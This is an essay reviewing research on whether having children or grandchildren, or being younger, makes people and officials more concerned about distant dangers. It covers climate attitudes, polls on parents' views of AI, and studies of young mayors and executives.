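Patience about money is an even poorer guide to how people weigh distant disasters. Someone who turns down 4% interest for waiting eight weeks is discounting the future at about 29% a year. If they applied that rate to everything, a disaster 25 years away would matter about one six-hundredth as much to them as the same disaster today. Some people who make that choice also save for their children's education, so they evidently don't apply the rate to everything.

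A general question about risk, answered on a 0–10 scale, doesn't show which risk a person wants to avoid. A safety researcher at an AI company who has just had a child might be more worried about the system she is testing. She might also be less willing to risk her salary by reporting it to a regulator. Her rating would fall in either case.

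## Whether parents and grandparents worry more about climate change and AI

A general question about risk can't show which danger a new parent has in mind, so some researchers ask about a specific one, most often climate change. Climate change will do much of its harm after many of today's voters have died. The legacy hypothesis predicts that people will worry more about it once they have a child or grandchild who will live through it.

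Many people assume that parents and grandparents worry more about climate change and AI. Campaigners have founded groups such as Extinction Rebellion Grandparents, and politicians often appeal to the interests of children and grandchildren. In Nintil's *On the relation between parenthood and caring about the future* (2019), the blogger José Luis Ricón quotes a common remark about childless people: "I have a stake in the future that they don't." He points out that even if parents do care more, the reason could be that people who already care about the future are more likely to have children.

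### Why simple comparisons mislead

Ricón made a simple comparison of parents and childless people, using a survey question about how much Americans value looking after nature. People with one child differed slightly (by 0.15 standard deviations) from childless people, but people with two or three children didn't clearly differ from those with none. If a first child changed people's concern for nature, it would be odd for a second to undo that.

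New parents also differ from other adults in ways unrelated to the baby. Thomas, Fisher and colleagues (2017) found in *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* that British people with a newborn were 29 on average, compared with 48 for the rest of the sample. The new parents' monthly income was about £360 higher. Younger people tend to worry more about climate change, so comparing new parents with all other adults could make it look as if having a baby causes the worry.

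*For the Future of Our Grandchildren* (Voorintholt, van den Berg and Soetevent, 2025) compares British parents aged 40 to 79 with and without grandchildren. In 2012–14, the grandparents scored 3.36 on a five-point scale of worry about climate change, and the other parents scored 3.56. This difference doesn't show that having grandchildren makes people worry less, because the grandparents were almost ten years older on average, and only 28% of them had a higher education qualification, against 45% of the others. Families who care little about the future may also have more children, and so more grandchildren.

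### What happens after a birth

Thomas and colleagues were the first to follow the same people before and after they had a child. They compared 18,176 people's answers to a British household survey in 2009–10 and 2012–13. In between, 1,656 of them had a child, 740 of them for the first time. The questions covered three attitudes to a green lifestyle and eleven habits, such as taking the bus.

Most habits and attitudes hardly changed after people had a baby. Compared with everyone else, new parents became slightly less likely to put on more clothes instead of turning on the heating, to use public transport or to share a car. Each of these fell by 0.11 to 0.15 points on a five-point scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. First-time parents also became a little less careful about switching off lights. The only clear increase was in the desire to do more for the environment among first-time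 parents who had been greener than average beforehand. It rose by 0.09 points on a three-point scale, but their habits didn't improve.

Habits are a poor guide to worry, though, because a father can be frightened about the climate in 2070 and still turn up the heating for a baby.

Milfont, Poortinga and Sibley (2020), in *Does having children increase environmental concern?*, came closer to measuring concern. They used a New Zealand study that surveyed 23,027 people up to seven times between 2009 and 2015 and recorded 1,522 births in that period. They registered their main analysis in advance, which left less room to pick favourable results, and allowed for changes in the years before a birth. The table shows how much parents' answers shifted after a birth, in standard deviations.

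| Statement or question | Change after a birth | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is real | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Humans cause climate change | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Willing to sacrifice some standard of living | −0.04 | −0.11 to 0.04 |
| Has made such sacrifices | 0.00 | −0.08 to 0.08 |
| Willing to change daily routine | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.20 |
| Has changed daily routine | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |

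None of the six changes is clearly different from zero. The ranges rule out a large effect, but parents could still have become somewhat more willing to change their routines. Only about 400 of the births were first births. For those parents, belief that climate change is real rose by 0.09, but the increase was no longer significant once Milfont and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they ran.

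The best evidence for the legacy hypothesis comes from the United States. Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, used a panel of 9,500 adults who answered the same questions in 2010, 2012 and 2014. He compared people who became parents with people who didn't, matching them on age, income, marital status, party and several other characteristics. Becoming a parent raised the share who thought climate change needed immediate action by 4.3 percentage points. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates of 2.6 to 6.1 points.

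To check the result, Gazmararian looked at trends before the birth and found that new parents' views had not already been changing. He also found that people who were parents throughout didn't change in the same way. People worried about the climate might avoid having children, which would distort the comparison, but he cites a 2021 Pew poll in which only 5% of childless adults under 50 said that climate change kept them from having children.

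These checks don't protect against chance, however. Only 187 people in the panel became parents, so a rise of 4.3 points amounts to about eight people. If one person in ten changed their answer between two surveys for unrelated reasons, the result could easily move by about 4.5 points in either direction. The effect also began to fade two to four years after the birth, when the child still had nearly a whole life ahead, much as new parents' caution faded in the German risk surveys.

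Zoch and Kapelle (2025), in *From parenthood to planet care?*, studied twenty times as many births. Their data, from the German Socio-Economic Panel for 1984 to 2020, included 108,340 observations of 12,198 people and 3,746 first or second births. Respondents reported each year how concerned they were about environmental protection and, from 2009, about the effects of climate change. Zoch and Kapelle compared each person's chance of being "very concerned" with the same person's chance more than two years before the birth.

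The share who were very concerned was at most about two percentage points lower around the birth and at most one point higher later. These differences are less than 5% of a standard deviation, and almost none is statistically distinguishable from zero. The exception was a small fall in environmental concern in the year before the birth, when parents would be expected to start thinking about the child's future. Concern returned to its earlier level as the children grew up but did not clearly rise above it.

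The averages hide differences between mothers and fathers that are hard to interpret. Fathers became less concerned about the environment until the child was about three, while mothers became more concerned two years before the birth. The pattern reversed for climate change, with mothers becoming less concerned and fathers more so. After a first birth, the fall among mothers was statistically significant in every later year. No theory of parental concern predicts that a mother will worry more about pollution and less about the climate. Zoch said in a notice on idw, a German science news service, that the data couldn't explain the difference.

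Gazmararian's finding could still be right for Americans. He asked whether the country should act, and a parent might support action without feeling more worried. But the German study had many more births and followed families for up to ten years afterward, so a lasting four-point rise in parents' concern looks unlikely, at least in Germany.

### Caring about a legacy without caring more about the climate

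The legacy hypothesis holds that having a child makes people care more about what they leave behind, which in turn makes them care more about the climate. *A Comprehensive Test of the Green Parenthood Effect*, which combines five studies of 49,164 people, supports only the first step. Parents consistently scored higher on concern about their legacy, and reminding them that they were parents raised that concern further. Neither the higher concern nor the reminder made any difference to their views on the environment, and parents were not reliably greener than other people.

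Parents may think of their legacy as a paid-off house, a good education or a set of values. These would all benefit a child in 2060, and parents have far more control over them than over global temperatures.

Gazmararian's experiments had a different result. When he asked half of 2,006 American adults to think about their children, or to imagine having some, their willingness to give up something today for the next generation rose by 0.17 standard deviations. In a second experiment, some of 1,269 parents wrote about their hopes for their children, and their willingness to make sacrifices for the future rose by 0.11 standard deviations. In both experiments the reminder also increased support for climate policy, which he attributes partly to people giving more weight to the future.

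The wording may be one reason for the disagreement. In the first experiment, Gazmararian asked people whether they would pay higher taxes for a climate policy that would help the next generation, so the question connected climate change with children. This connection was weaker in the second experiment, and so was the effect on support for climate policy.

Reminders of parenthood may also affect people in a way that having children does not. Thomas and colleagues describe a study in which people judged asbestos more harshly when asked to take the role of a parent, whereas having children at home seemed to make no difference. Most parents answering a survey about energy policy are probably not thinking about their children.

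Children can change their parents' minds more directly by talking to them. In a field experiment in US middle schools, described by Voorintholt and colleagues, pupils took a climate course that included interviewing a parent. Their parents became more concerned about climate change, especially fathers and conservatives. This is a socialisation effect, since the course didn't change the parents' stake in their children's future. But a school programme in Chile about the use and disposal of plastics had no effect on parents' behaviour.

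### Becoming a grandparent

Grandparents are a good test of the hypothesis because the people who decide about distant dangers are often old enough to have grandchildren. By the formula used earlier, a 72-year-old with two 40-year-old children has a stake of 0.95 in an event 25 years away. A first grandchild, weighted at a quarter, would raise that to about 1.2. People also have little control over when they become grandparents, so becoming one should reflect their own attitudes less than having a baby does.

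Voorintholt and colleagues surveyed 6,216 people whose eldest child was at least fourteen at the start, first in 2012–14 and again in 2018–20. They asked people whether they agreed that climate change was too distant a problem to worry them, and scored disagreement as worry on a scale from 1 to 5. Between the two surveys, 562 respondents became grandparents.

In the first of two designs, Voorintholt and colleagues compared each person's answers over time. New grandparents' worry rose by 0.03 points more than other people's. In the second, they used the sex of the first child. Women in England and Wales have their first child about three years younger than men do, so people whose first child is a girl tend to become grandparents sooner. At any given age, they were 5.4 percentage points more likely to have a grandchild than people whose first child was a boy, and their worry about climate change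 was 0.03 points lower. If grandchildren explain the whole difference in worry, having one lowers worry by about 0.03 / 0.054, or 0.55 points.

| | Same people over time | Sex of the first child |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a grandchild on worry | +0.03 | −0.55 |
| 95% range | −0.05 to 0.11 | −1.29 to 0.19 |
| What could make it wrong | Something else changes when the grandchild arrives | A daughter affects her parents' worry directly |

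The two designs could go wrong for different reasons, so a single hidden flaw is unlikely to explain why neither found a positive effect. For example, illness in the family could affect both the timing of a grandchild and a person's worries, which would distort only the first comparison. A daughter who talks her parents into caring about the climate would distort only the second.

But the second design is too imprecise to provide much independent support. Dividing by 0.054 multiplies every error by more than eighteen, so the range runs from a very large fall in worry to a small rise. A large positive effect is therefore unlikely, but the evidence against a small one comes almost entirely from the first design, where the effect is probably no more than 0.11 points. That is less than half the rise of about 0.23 points in everyone's worry between the two surveys.

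Younger grandparents may be an exception. Among people born between 1957 and 1972, becoming a grandparent raised worry by 0.13 points, with a margin of error of about 0.12, while older people showed no clear change. One possible reason is that a person who becomes a grandparent at 55 can expect to see more of the grandchild's life, and so more of the warming. Younger grandparents may also have had less time to get used to being grandparents, or belong to a generation that takes climate change more seriously. The second design didn't confirm the difference between age groups, so it needs testing again in another country.

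### Why a larger stake might not bring more worry

New parents are short of time and money, which could make them think less about distant problems. The University of Bath's *Parents want to act on climate change* surveyed 1,001 British parents of children under 15 and found that many were deeply worried but lacked the time or affordable options to live differently. Zoch and Kapelle suggest the pressure might also change what parents believe. Someone who now drives everywhere and buys disposable nappies may decide that the environment matters less, because that is easier than feeling guilty.

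The pressures of a newborn could explain why concern in Germany dipped around a birth and later recovered, but they can't easily explain why it didn't rise above its old level once the children were at school. Grandparents are usually free of those pressures, and their worry didn't rise either.

Some people may become concerned well before they have a child. A woman who has always expected to have children might have been thinking about their future since she was twenty, and a survey would then detect no change when her baby was born. Milfont and colleagues found no build-up in beliefs about climate change in the years before a birth, and Gazmararian found none in the survey before it. These checks would miss a concern that began ten years earlier. If such early concern is common, childless people who intend to have children already behave like parents, and whether a decision-maker has a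 child would be a poor measure of how much they care about the future.

Parents might also protect themselves with optimism, as many people at risk of Huntington disease seem to do when they underestimate their chance of having it. Voorintholt and colleagues tested a version of this idea among grandparents. Becoming a grandparent made people slightly calmer but didn't clearly make them more optimistic about the future. Compared with older new grandparents, younger ones became more optimistic but also more worried about climate change, which is the opposite of what we would expect if optimism suppressed worry.

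However, that test used a general question about optimism over the previous two weeks. Someone could be pessimistic about their health and still refuse to think about the climate.

The least convincing explanation is that answers were already too close to the top of the scale to rise further. Average worry in the British survey started at about 3.5 out of 5, most Germans chose the middle answer in most years, and 54% of people in Gazmararian's panel supported immediate action. Answers also moved in the population as a whole. In New Zealand, belief that humans cause climate change rose by 0.06 standard deviations a year, as much as it appeared to rise after a birth.

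A personal stake in the future should matter only to people who believe in the danger. If a parent thinks scientists have exaggerated climate change, a new baby gives them no reason to worry about it. Consistent with this, Thomas and colleagues found that green intentions rose only among people who were already concerned. Gazmararian found that sceptics and believers changed by similar amounts, but his sample of 187 new parents was too small to reliably detect a difference.

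### Parents' hopes and fears about AI

The results for climate change might not carry over to AI. Climate change gets worse gradually, and most adults formed a view of it years ago. Many parents have only recently heard that AI could kill everyone, and the people who warn about this often expect it within a decade or two. Even if having children or grandchildren makes no measurable difference to how much people worry about 2070, it could make more difference to how much they worry about 2035.

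So far, polls have found that parents are more positive about AI than other adults. YouGov surveyed about 1,100 US citizens at the end of March 2026 and a similar number in early April.

| Share of US adults | Parents of under-18s | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful about advances in AI | 34% | 21% |
| Excited about advances in AI | 28% | 13% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on their own life | 44% | 27% |
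| A great deal of trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 12% | 4% |
| Think it a bad idea to let children use AI tools | 42% | 58% |

"Other adults" includes people whose children have grown up, so the table doesn't compare parents with childless people. It also doesn't separate the effect of parenthood from that of age, since many of the other adults are retired and older Americans are less excited about AI. Parents of young children probably use AI more too. In the same polls, 39% of them had asked it for advice on a personal matter, compared with 25% of all adults, and 34% had used it to help with homework.

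Still, the poll is some evidence against the idea that anyone responsible for a child will be wary of new technology. Parents gave milder answers than adults overall even to questions about children. Among parents, 30% thought AI would improve the education of children born this year and 37% thought it would make it worse, compared with 21% and 51% of all adults. Among fathers, 24% expected AI to do parenting more good than harm, compared with 12% of mothers. A parent who expects AI to cure diseases and provide good tutors has a stake in getting it sooner.

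Some parents are frightened of AI. *Parents confront a new fear*, a CNN report (Shammas, 2026), describes Molly Kinder walking home after dropping her children at elementary school and stopping in the street when she read posts by AI insiders warning of human extinction. Her children had given her a stake in the future for years, but the warnings were new. The studies of births measure what happens when people gain a child while their information stays roughly the same. They would miss a reaction like hers, which may depend on having both a child and new information about the danger.

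Reports of this kind can't show whether parents react more strongly than other people. Someone without children might have stopped in the street too.

### Danger to children and danger to everyone

A test of campaign messages offers some evidence on which fears move people. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote eighteen messages about the risks of AI, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans, who each saw fifteen random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Each message came up about three times per person.

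Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most groups. Messages about children also came second among non-parents, which suggests that people don't need to have a child to respond to a threat to children. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded especially strongly to messages about children and jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues take this as a sign that people of grandparent age worry about AI's effects on society, though the result could reflect age as much as having children.

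People worried mostly about immediate dangers to children. In focus groups, they kept mentioning Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after heavy use of chatbots. In a five-country survey that June, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% about a friendship with one. These parents might press hard for age limits on chatbots but have no opinion about tests for catastrophic risk.

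Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and they argue for talking about everyday harms instead of extinction. Participants had to choose between messages, so the results show which messages they found more compelling but not whether any would make them act. Three sentences may also not represent a theme well. One badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

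Extinction may have scored low because people don't believe it will happen or because they avoid thinking about it. Trippenbach and colleagues favour avoidance, citing research on how people avoid reminders of death. Parents may do this more than others if they are also avoiding the thought of their children's deaths. A survey could then find them calmer about extinction than childless people, even though they have more to lose.

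Neither the message test nor YouGov's spring figures for parents show whether parents worry more about extinction than childless people of the same age. A poll that asked both groups would be a start, but it would have the same problems as the early climate surveys. A better study would ask the same people before and after they had a first child. To have a good chance of detecting a change of 4.3 points, the size Gazmararian found, it would need about 420 new parents, again assuming that one person in ten would change their answer anyway. About 2% of his panel became parents over four years, so a similar panel would need more than 21,000 members. The German panel interviews around 20,000 people a year, and Zoch and Kapelle recorded about a hundred first or second births in it each year. Adding a question about AI to that panel could therefore give a first answer in about four years.

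## Whether younger officials make more far-sighted policy

People's own stake in the future shrinks as they age, though having a child gives them a further stake in it. If people's choices depend on how many years they have left, we should expect younger voters to want more far-sighted policies and younger officials to adopt them.

### Younger and older voters

On average, younger people seem to care more about the environment than older people. *Young versus Old Politicians in Local Politics* (Baskaran, Hessami and Schirner, 2024), a study of town councils in Bavaria, cites Andor and colleagues, who found that older people worry less about climate change and would give less money to environmental policies. It also cites Ahlfeldt and colleagues, who found that young Swiss voters were more likely to support environmental initiatives.

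The implications for government depend on whether this gap is an age effect or a cohort effect. If people worry less as they get older, today's worried 30-year-olds will be indifferent by 70, and governments will always need young members to make up for the indifference of older ones. If the gap comes from upbringing, the worried generation will still be worried when it is old and in charge.

The British survey of grandparents described earlier gives a rough test, because it followed the same people for about six years. If ageing alone explained why the grandparents worried less than the younger parents, each person's worry should have fallen by about 0.12 points in that time. Instead, average worry rose by almost twice as much. That rise could mask a small age effect, but whatever happened in those years clearly mattered more than getting older.

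In the United States, older people now seem more likely than the young to put the climate first. The Environmental Voter Project's *Gray is the New Green* (2025) estimates that people aged 65 and over make up 34.3% of the voters in 20 states who are likely to rank climate or the environment as their top political priority, while those aged 18 to 34 make up 18.8%. About 14% of older voters put the climate first, compared with 7.7% of the youngest group, so the gap isn't just due to the number of older registered voters. But these figures come from the campaign group's own predictive model.

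The model's estimate of the share of climate-first voters among the young was also 29.7% in 2023, almost four times the 2025 figure. Lifespan and upbringing cannot change enough in two years to explain the fall. The group studied 18 states in 2023 and 20 in 2025, which may explain a little of it. More likely, young people began to worry more about something else. A voter can put rent first and still be frightened about 2060, so the ranking is a poor measure of how much people care about the distant future.

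### Forests under young mayors in Brazil

Deforestation is a good test of whether officials look ahead, because clearing forest brings pasture and jobs now, while the damage to the climate builds up over decades. In *Young Politicians and Long-Term Policy*, Dahis, de las Heras and Saavedra (2023) studied mayors in the Brazilian Amazon, where satellites record how much forest each municipality loses every year. Enforcing environmental law is mainly a federal job, but mayors can affect deforestation by encouraging farming, building infrastructure or ignoring illegal clearing.

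Suppose a 30-year-old beats a 60-year-old. Nobody can observe how much forest the town would have lost under the 60-year-old, so Dahis and colleagues look for a similar town where, say, a 62-year-old beat a 28-year-old. They use only close races, in which luck plausibly settled the result, and estimate

D = β × W + f(m) + A + T + Z

D is the forest that people cleared in a town in a given year, as a percentage of the town's forest in 2000. W is 1 if the young candidate won and 0 if not. The young candidate's margin of victory or defeat is m, and f(m) is a pair of straight lines, one for wins and one for losses. A adjusts for the two candidates' ages in ten-year bands, T for the year, and Z for the town's population and the mayor's sex, party leaning, education, marital status and term. The result, β, is the gap between the two lines at a margin of zero.

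Only races decided by less than about ten percentage points count, and closer races get more weight. A race won by one point gets about nine times the weight of a race won by nine.

Dahis and colleagues define a young candidate as one in the youngest fifth of all candidates that year, roughly age 35 or under. In the 169 races that qualified between 2004 and 2016, the young candidate won 79, and the rival was almost 18 years older on average.

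When a young candidate won, annual deforestation was 0.56 percentage points lower, against an average of 0.76% of the forest. This 74% reduction equals about 25 square kilometres a year in a typical Amazon municipality. Greenhouse gas emissions per unit of economic output also fell.

The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The 95% range for the fall in clearing runs from 0.19 to 0.93 points, and a fall of 0.93 points would be more than all the clearing in an average town. The range should probably be wider, because the 637 yearly observations come from 169 races and the years of one mayor's term aren't independent. None of the error calculations that Dahis and colleagues report allows for this. The estimated fall in emissions intensity, 11.7 kg of carbon dioxide per real of output, is more than twice the average in the comparison towns, so it can't be taken literally.

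Some of the checks also leave room for doubt. Dahis and colleagues repeated the analysis with deforestation four years earlier, when the winner couldn't yet have affected it. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the estimate was a fall of 0.37 points, about two-thirds as large as the main result, so towns that later elected young mayors may already have been clearing less forest. When Dahis and colleagues gave all the close races equal weight, the effect shrank and was no longer significant. It disappeared when they counted only people up to 29 as young, though that left just 166 yearly observations.

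They also conclude that young mayors saved forest without significant effects on the local economy. But their estimate for output per person is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly a third. Protecting the forest would be far-sighted in a more demanding sense if it did cost that much, because the town's voters would be paying for it.

### Lifespan, career or schooling

Young mayors might protect the forest because they will live to see the consequences, or because they learned about climate change at school. Career ambition should instead push them towards quick economic growth that impresses voters.

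Dahis and colleagues found little sign of such ambition. Under young mayors, farming's share of the local economy fell by 6.8 percentage points, education's share of the budget rose by 3 points, and the town took on less long-term debt. In a first draft, *Politicians' Age and Long-Term Policy* (2022), they took this kind of evidence to mean that young mayors' longer remaining lives influence policy more than their ambition does. By 2023 they instead credited the mayors' generation, although the conclusion of that year's working paper still mentions a "longer time horizon". In another version, they also report that young mayors hired more young bureaucrats.

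The explanation changed mainly because of a test that used every close race between candidates of different ages. If remaining lifespan matters, a 50-year-old who beats a 60-year-old should protect more forest, just as a 30-year-old who beats a 40-year-old does. The candidates were about 11 years apart on average. Scaling the main result down to that gap suggests a fall in deforestation of about 0.35 points, but the estimate was a rise of 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.2. This is good evidence against a benefit that grows steadily with each extra year of remaining life.

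The table shows the change in yearly forest clearing, in percentage points, by the age gap between the candidates. The margins of error are about 0.4 to 0.6 points in the middle column and 0.2 to 0.4 in the last.

| Age gap | A candidate of about 35 or under wins | The younger candidate wins, at any age |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 years | −0.67 | +0.04 |
| 10–19 years | −0.72 | −0.05 |
| 20–29 years | −0.36 | +0.24 |
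| 30 years or more | −0.41 | −0.03 |

The middle column also fits poorly with the generational explanation. A wider age gap means a bigger difference in both schooling and remaining life, so either should produce a larger effect further down the table, but the effect is larger for narrow gaps. A 34-year-old and a 40-year-old went to school at nearly the same time and have similar life expectancies, yet electing the 34-year-old over the 40-year-old seems to save more forest than electing a 34-year-old over a 60-year-old. This may be due to chance or to some other quality of young candidates in close races.

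Dahis and colleagues also found that older mayors with degrees cleared less forest than older mayors without them, but found no such difference among young mayors. They suggest this is because schools now teach everyone about the environment. This fits the generational explanation, though older mayors with degrees may differ from other older mayors in other ways, such as whether they own a farm.

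A sharper test would compare people born in the same year across elections. Those who were 35 at the 2004 election were 47 in 2016. If schooling explains the result, a 47-year-old winner in 2016 should have protected the forest about as well as a 35-year-old winner in 2004. If age explains it, the 47-year-old should have behaved like other middle-aged mayors. Dahis and colleagues credit the new generation on the basis of two tests, neither of which makes this comparison.

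Dahis and colleagues also expected married mayors to be greener, because they were more likely to have children. Marriage made no clear difference among young mayors, but among older ones, clearing was 0.60 points higher under married mayors than unmarried ones. Marriage is a crude proxy for parenthood, but the result does not support the legacy hypothesis.

Traits other than age also seem to matter. *Women Political Leaders as Agents of Environmental Change* (Berniell, Marchionni and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to Brazilian races between a man and a woman and found that women mayors also reduced emissions and deforestation. A woman of 50 can expect to live only slightly longer than a man of 50, so remaining life expectancy is unlikely to explain that result.

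Forest loss resembles a catastrophic risk in that the benefits of preventing it come late and go mostly to people outside the town. Even a mayor who expects to live until 2070 gains almost nothing personally from protecting her town's forest, since one town hardly affects the world's temperature. Unlike a prevented pandemic, though, a protected forest is visible to voters in satellite images.

### Day care in Japan and Bavaria

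Japanese mayors control much of their towns' welfare spending, face no term limits, and have a median age of 62 when elected. In *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter*, McClean (2023) collected data on 12,191 candidates in 6,371 elections between 2006 and 2019 and compared towns where a candidate under 50 narrowly beat someone older with towns where such a candidate narrowly lost.

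McClean compared spending in the year before the election with spending in the year after. Where the younger candidate won, the child welfare spending that mayors control rose by about 36%, or about $192 per child, relative to the other towns. Young mayors at least doubled long-term investment, such as building day-care centres, and cut short-term subsidies for families by about 23%. They made no clear change to spending on the elderly. One young mayor told McClean that he had asked older residents to accept less, met strong opposition and found the money elsewhere.

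Cutting a subsidy this year to build a nursery that opens in three years clearly favors later benefits over earlier ones, and it is the best evidence in these studies that younger officials plan further ahead. But mayors paid for some of the building with municipal bonds, which pass part of the cost to future residents. The effect may also be much smaller in ordinary elections. Across all elections, mayors under 50 raised child-welfare spending by only about 7%, though that estimate lacks the benefit of the close-race comparison.

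If young mayors were courting young voters, the effect should have been larger in towns with younger electorates. McClean found a smaller estimate there (21%, compared with 56% where the median voter was 50 or over), although the difference could be due to chance.

Having children made a clearer difference. Mayors under 50 who were raising children increased spending by 55%, and those without children by 22%. One mayor said he had struggled to find a day-care place for his child, as had many of his friends. This is self-interest or sympathy based on daily experience, and probably has little to do with a parent's stake in 2060. A mayor's toddler may have left day care before a new centre opens. Most older mayors have presumably been parents too, but one of them couldn't understand "why young people are complaining about a lack of child care support".

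Young mayors also told McClean that Japan's shrinking population gave them a sense of crisis, and that they wanted policies that would last 20 or 30 years. Older mayors spoke of what they could achieve in one term. This difference may reflect career length as well as remaining life, since McClean's idea of a time horizon includes both. Because there are no term limits, a 45-year-old mayor can expect to still be in office when a new building opens, and to get credit for it.

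Baskaran and colleagues studied officials who can't act alone. In Bavarian council elections, voters choose among candidates within each party, and a few votes often decide who takes the party's last seats. If n seats are in doubt, and Y of the T candidates competing for them are young, then on average

Y/T × n

young candidates should win. With two young and two older candidates competing for two seats, the expected number is one. If both young candidates win, the council has one more young member than expected, purely by luck. Baskaran and colleagues used these lucky gains and losses in 355 municipalities to estimate what young councillors do. Comparing members of the same party is an advantage over the studies of mayors, where a young winner may also bring a different party to power.

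Baskaran and colleagues counted councillors aged 40 or under as young. Raising the young share of a council by ten percentage points, or 1.6 members in a council of 16, increased social spending by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 8.5% of the budget. Almost all of the increase went to child care, and the number of child-care places rose slightly. An earlier draft, *Young vs. Old Politicians and Public Spending Priorities*, also found an increase in spending on schools. The newer version, which uses more elections and a different way of identifying close races, no longer finds an effect on schools. The effect on child care became statistically insignificant when Baskaran and colleagues looked only at the closest races.

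Young councillors seem to have persuaded colleagues rather than outvoted them. Their effect was clear only in smaller councils, in councils with few parties, and when they belonged to the largest party. It was also larger where few women sat on the council, perhaps because child care was not yet on the agenda. A single member can therefore change a small body's priorities by raising a subject the others would have ignored, which is relevant to any committee that considers unlikely disasters.

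Child care is a weak test of far-sightedness, though. Parents benefit within a year or two, and most of the councillors pressing for it were at an age when they would know many such parents. A councillor can represent young families well without considering the long-term future.

### Election-year spending in Italy

A longer career ahead can also make officials more short-sighted. *Does a politician's age affect their policies?* (Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, World Economic Forum, 2015) uses close elections to compare younger and older Italian mayors. Over a whole term, both groups taxed and spent about the same on average. But younger mayors raised spending and revenue more just before an election, and mayors who did this were more likely to be re-elected.

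The study considers whether energy, patience or ambition explains why young mayors invested more and won more money from higher levels of government before elections. If they were more energetic, they should have won more money every year. If they were more patient, they should have invested more throughout the term. The timing points to ambition, because a young politician has more future elections to win.

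This fits Besley's model, in which officials who value their future terms more have more to lose by displeasing voters. McClean mentions researchers who argue that older politicians are better placed to adopt long-term policies because seniority and safe seats protect them.

This is the most worrying result for catastrophic risk. Money spent on disease surveillance or on testing AI models produces nothing that voters can see before an election, so an ambitious official has a reason to postpone it. The evidence from Italian mayors shows that young officials timed public spending to suit their own careers. It doesn't show that they neglected such precautions, since total spending was the same and the researchers' summary doesn't mention disaster prevention.

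Career ambition does not always stop young officials from investing for the long term. Japanese mayors also face no term limits, yet young ones still cut subsidies to pay for new nurseries. However, nurseries are popular with parents and mayors can take credit for opening them, so building them may also help a mayor win re-election.

### Emotion in the German parliament

Young officials might feel more strongly about the distant future even where party and voters limit what they can do. In *An emotional climate*, Diener (2026) looked for this in about 33,000 speeches from the German Bundestag between 2011 and 2020. People's voices tend to rise in pitch when they are emotionally engaged, and politicians find pitch harder to fake than words. Diener therefore compared each member's pitch in speeches mentioning the climate with that member's pitch in other speeches.

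Members' pitch was 0.28 standard deviations higher when they spoke about the climate than about other subjects, and the difference grew from about 0.12 in 2011 to more than 0.35 in 2020. It did not vary detectably with age, and the estimate rules out a gap of more than about 0.2 standard deviations between members aged 35 and 65. Other researchers have found that young members speak about the climate more often. Diener suggests that party leaders may choose them to speak on it because they look credible, which would make the number of speeches a poor guide to personal commitment.

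Fear of climate change and anger at climate policy could both raise a speaker's pitch. An older conservative who hates wind turbines might therefore sound as engaged as a young Green who fears floods, which would hide an age gap in concern about the climate. Diener also suggests that parenthood may make older members think beyond their own lifetimes, but he had no information about their families. The rise in pitch over time is easier to interpret. Similar politicians became more engaged as the danger became more prominent, much as ordinary people's worry rose in Britain.

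A raised voice is weak evidence of how a member would decide on policy. Almost all of these members also knew that climate change was a live political issue, whereas a politician who has never seriously considered an AI catastrophe has no feelings about it for an audio recording to detect.

### How much a longer life explains

The Brazilian candidates' ages give them only modestly different stakes in the future. At US death rates, a 33-year-old has about a 90% chance of living another 25 years and a 51-year-old about 70%, so the younger mayor's stake in an event 25 years away is about 1.3 times the older one's, before counting any children. Such a small difference is unlikely to cut forest clearing by three-quarters, particularly when one town has so little influence on the climate.

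Having more years left to live may explain part of the difference in Japan, where younger mayors talked about the next 20 or 30 years and moved money towards later benefits. But a longer career ahead and current family life would lead to much the same choices. In Italy, younger mayors were more short-termist just before elections, and in Germany they were no more engaged than older ones. Ambition is the explanation with the clearest support, but the evidence comes from only one country and covers only the timing of ordinary spending.

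Upbringing may matter more than a personal stake in the future for environmental policy, but the Brazilian evidence is too fragile to show it. The finding would also be hard to apply to other dangers. Today's young Brazilians learned about deforestation at school, but hardly anyone over 30 had lessons on engineered pandemics or loss of control over AI. If schooling matters most, younger officials will be more far-sighted only about the dangers they were taught about.

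Voters' ages seem to matter less for mayors than for legislators. Baskaran and colleagues found that young councillors did less for child care in towns with more residents over 50, but the evidence was weak, and their earlier draft had emphasized the finding more. McClean reports that Curry and Haydon found older members of the US Congress were only slightly more likely to introduce minor bills on issues important to seniors. For prominent bills, the number of older voters in the district mattered instead. No group of voters is obviously tied to extinction risk in this way, so an official's own priorities may matter more.

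Those priorities don't necessarily lead to caution. In the surveys discussed earlier, people became less willing to take risks as they aged. A 35-year-old on a committee overseeing AI may care more than a 70-year-old colleague about what the world will be like in 2060, and still be more willing to take risks with it.

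## Whether executives' children and ages change what firms do

Chief executives can often change a company's course with less resistance than mayors face from councillors and voters, so any effect of having children or many years left to live should be easier to see in companies than in politics. Researchers have looked for this effect in pay, hiring, investment and pollution, where the stakes are far smaller than in a catastrophe that could kill millions of people.

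### Daughters and social-responsibility ratings

For *Shaped by their daughters*, Cronqvist and Yu (2017) studied companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between 1992 and 2012. No database listed executives' children, so they searched public sources and found 1,084 children of 416 chief executives. They compared this family data with ratings of each company's social responsibility by the analytics firm Kinder, Lydenberg and Domini (KLD).

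Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher on corporate social responsibility than the median firm, after adjusting for industry, family size and other characteristics of the firm and the executive. This is about a quarter of the effect of having a female chief executive. Cronqvist and Yu attribute the difference to socialisation, arguing that women tend to care more about other people and that fathers take on some of their daughters' preferences.

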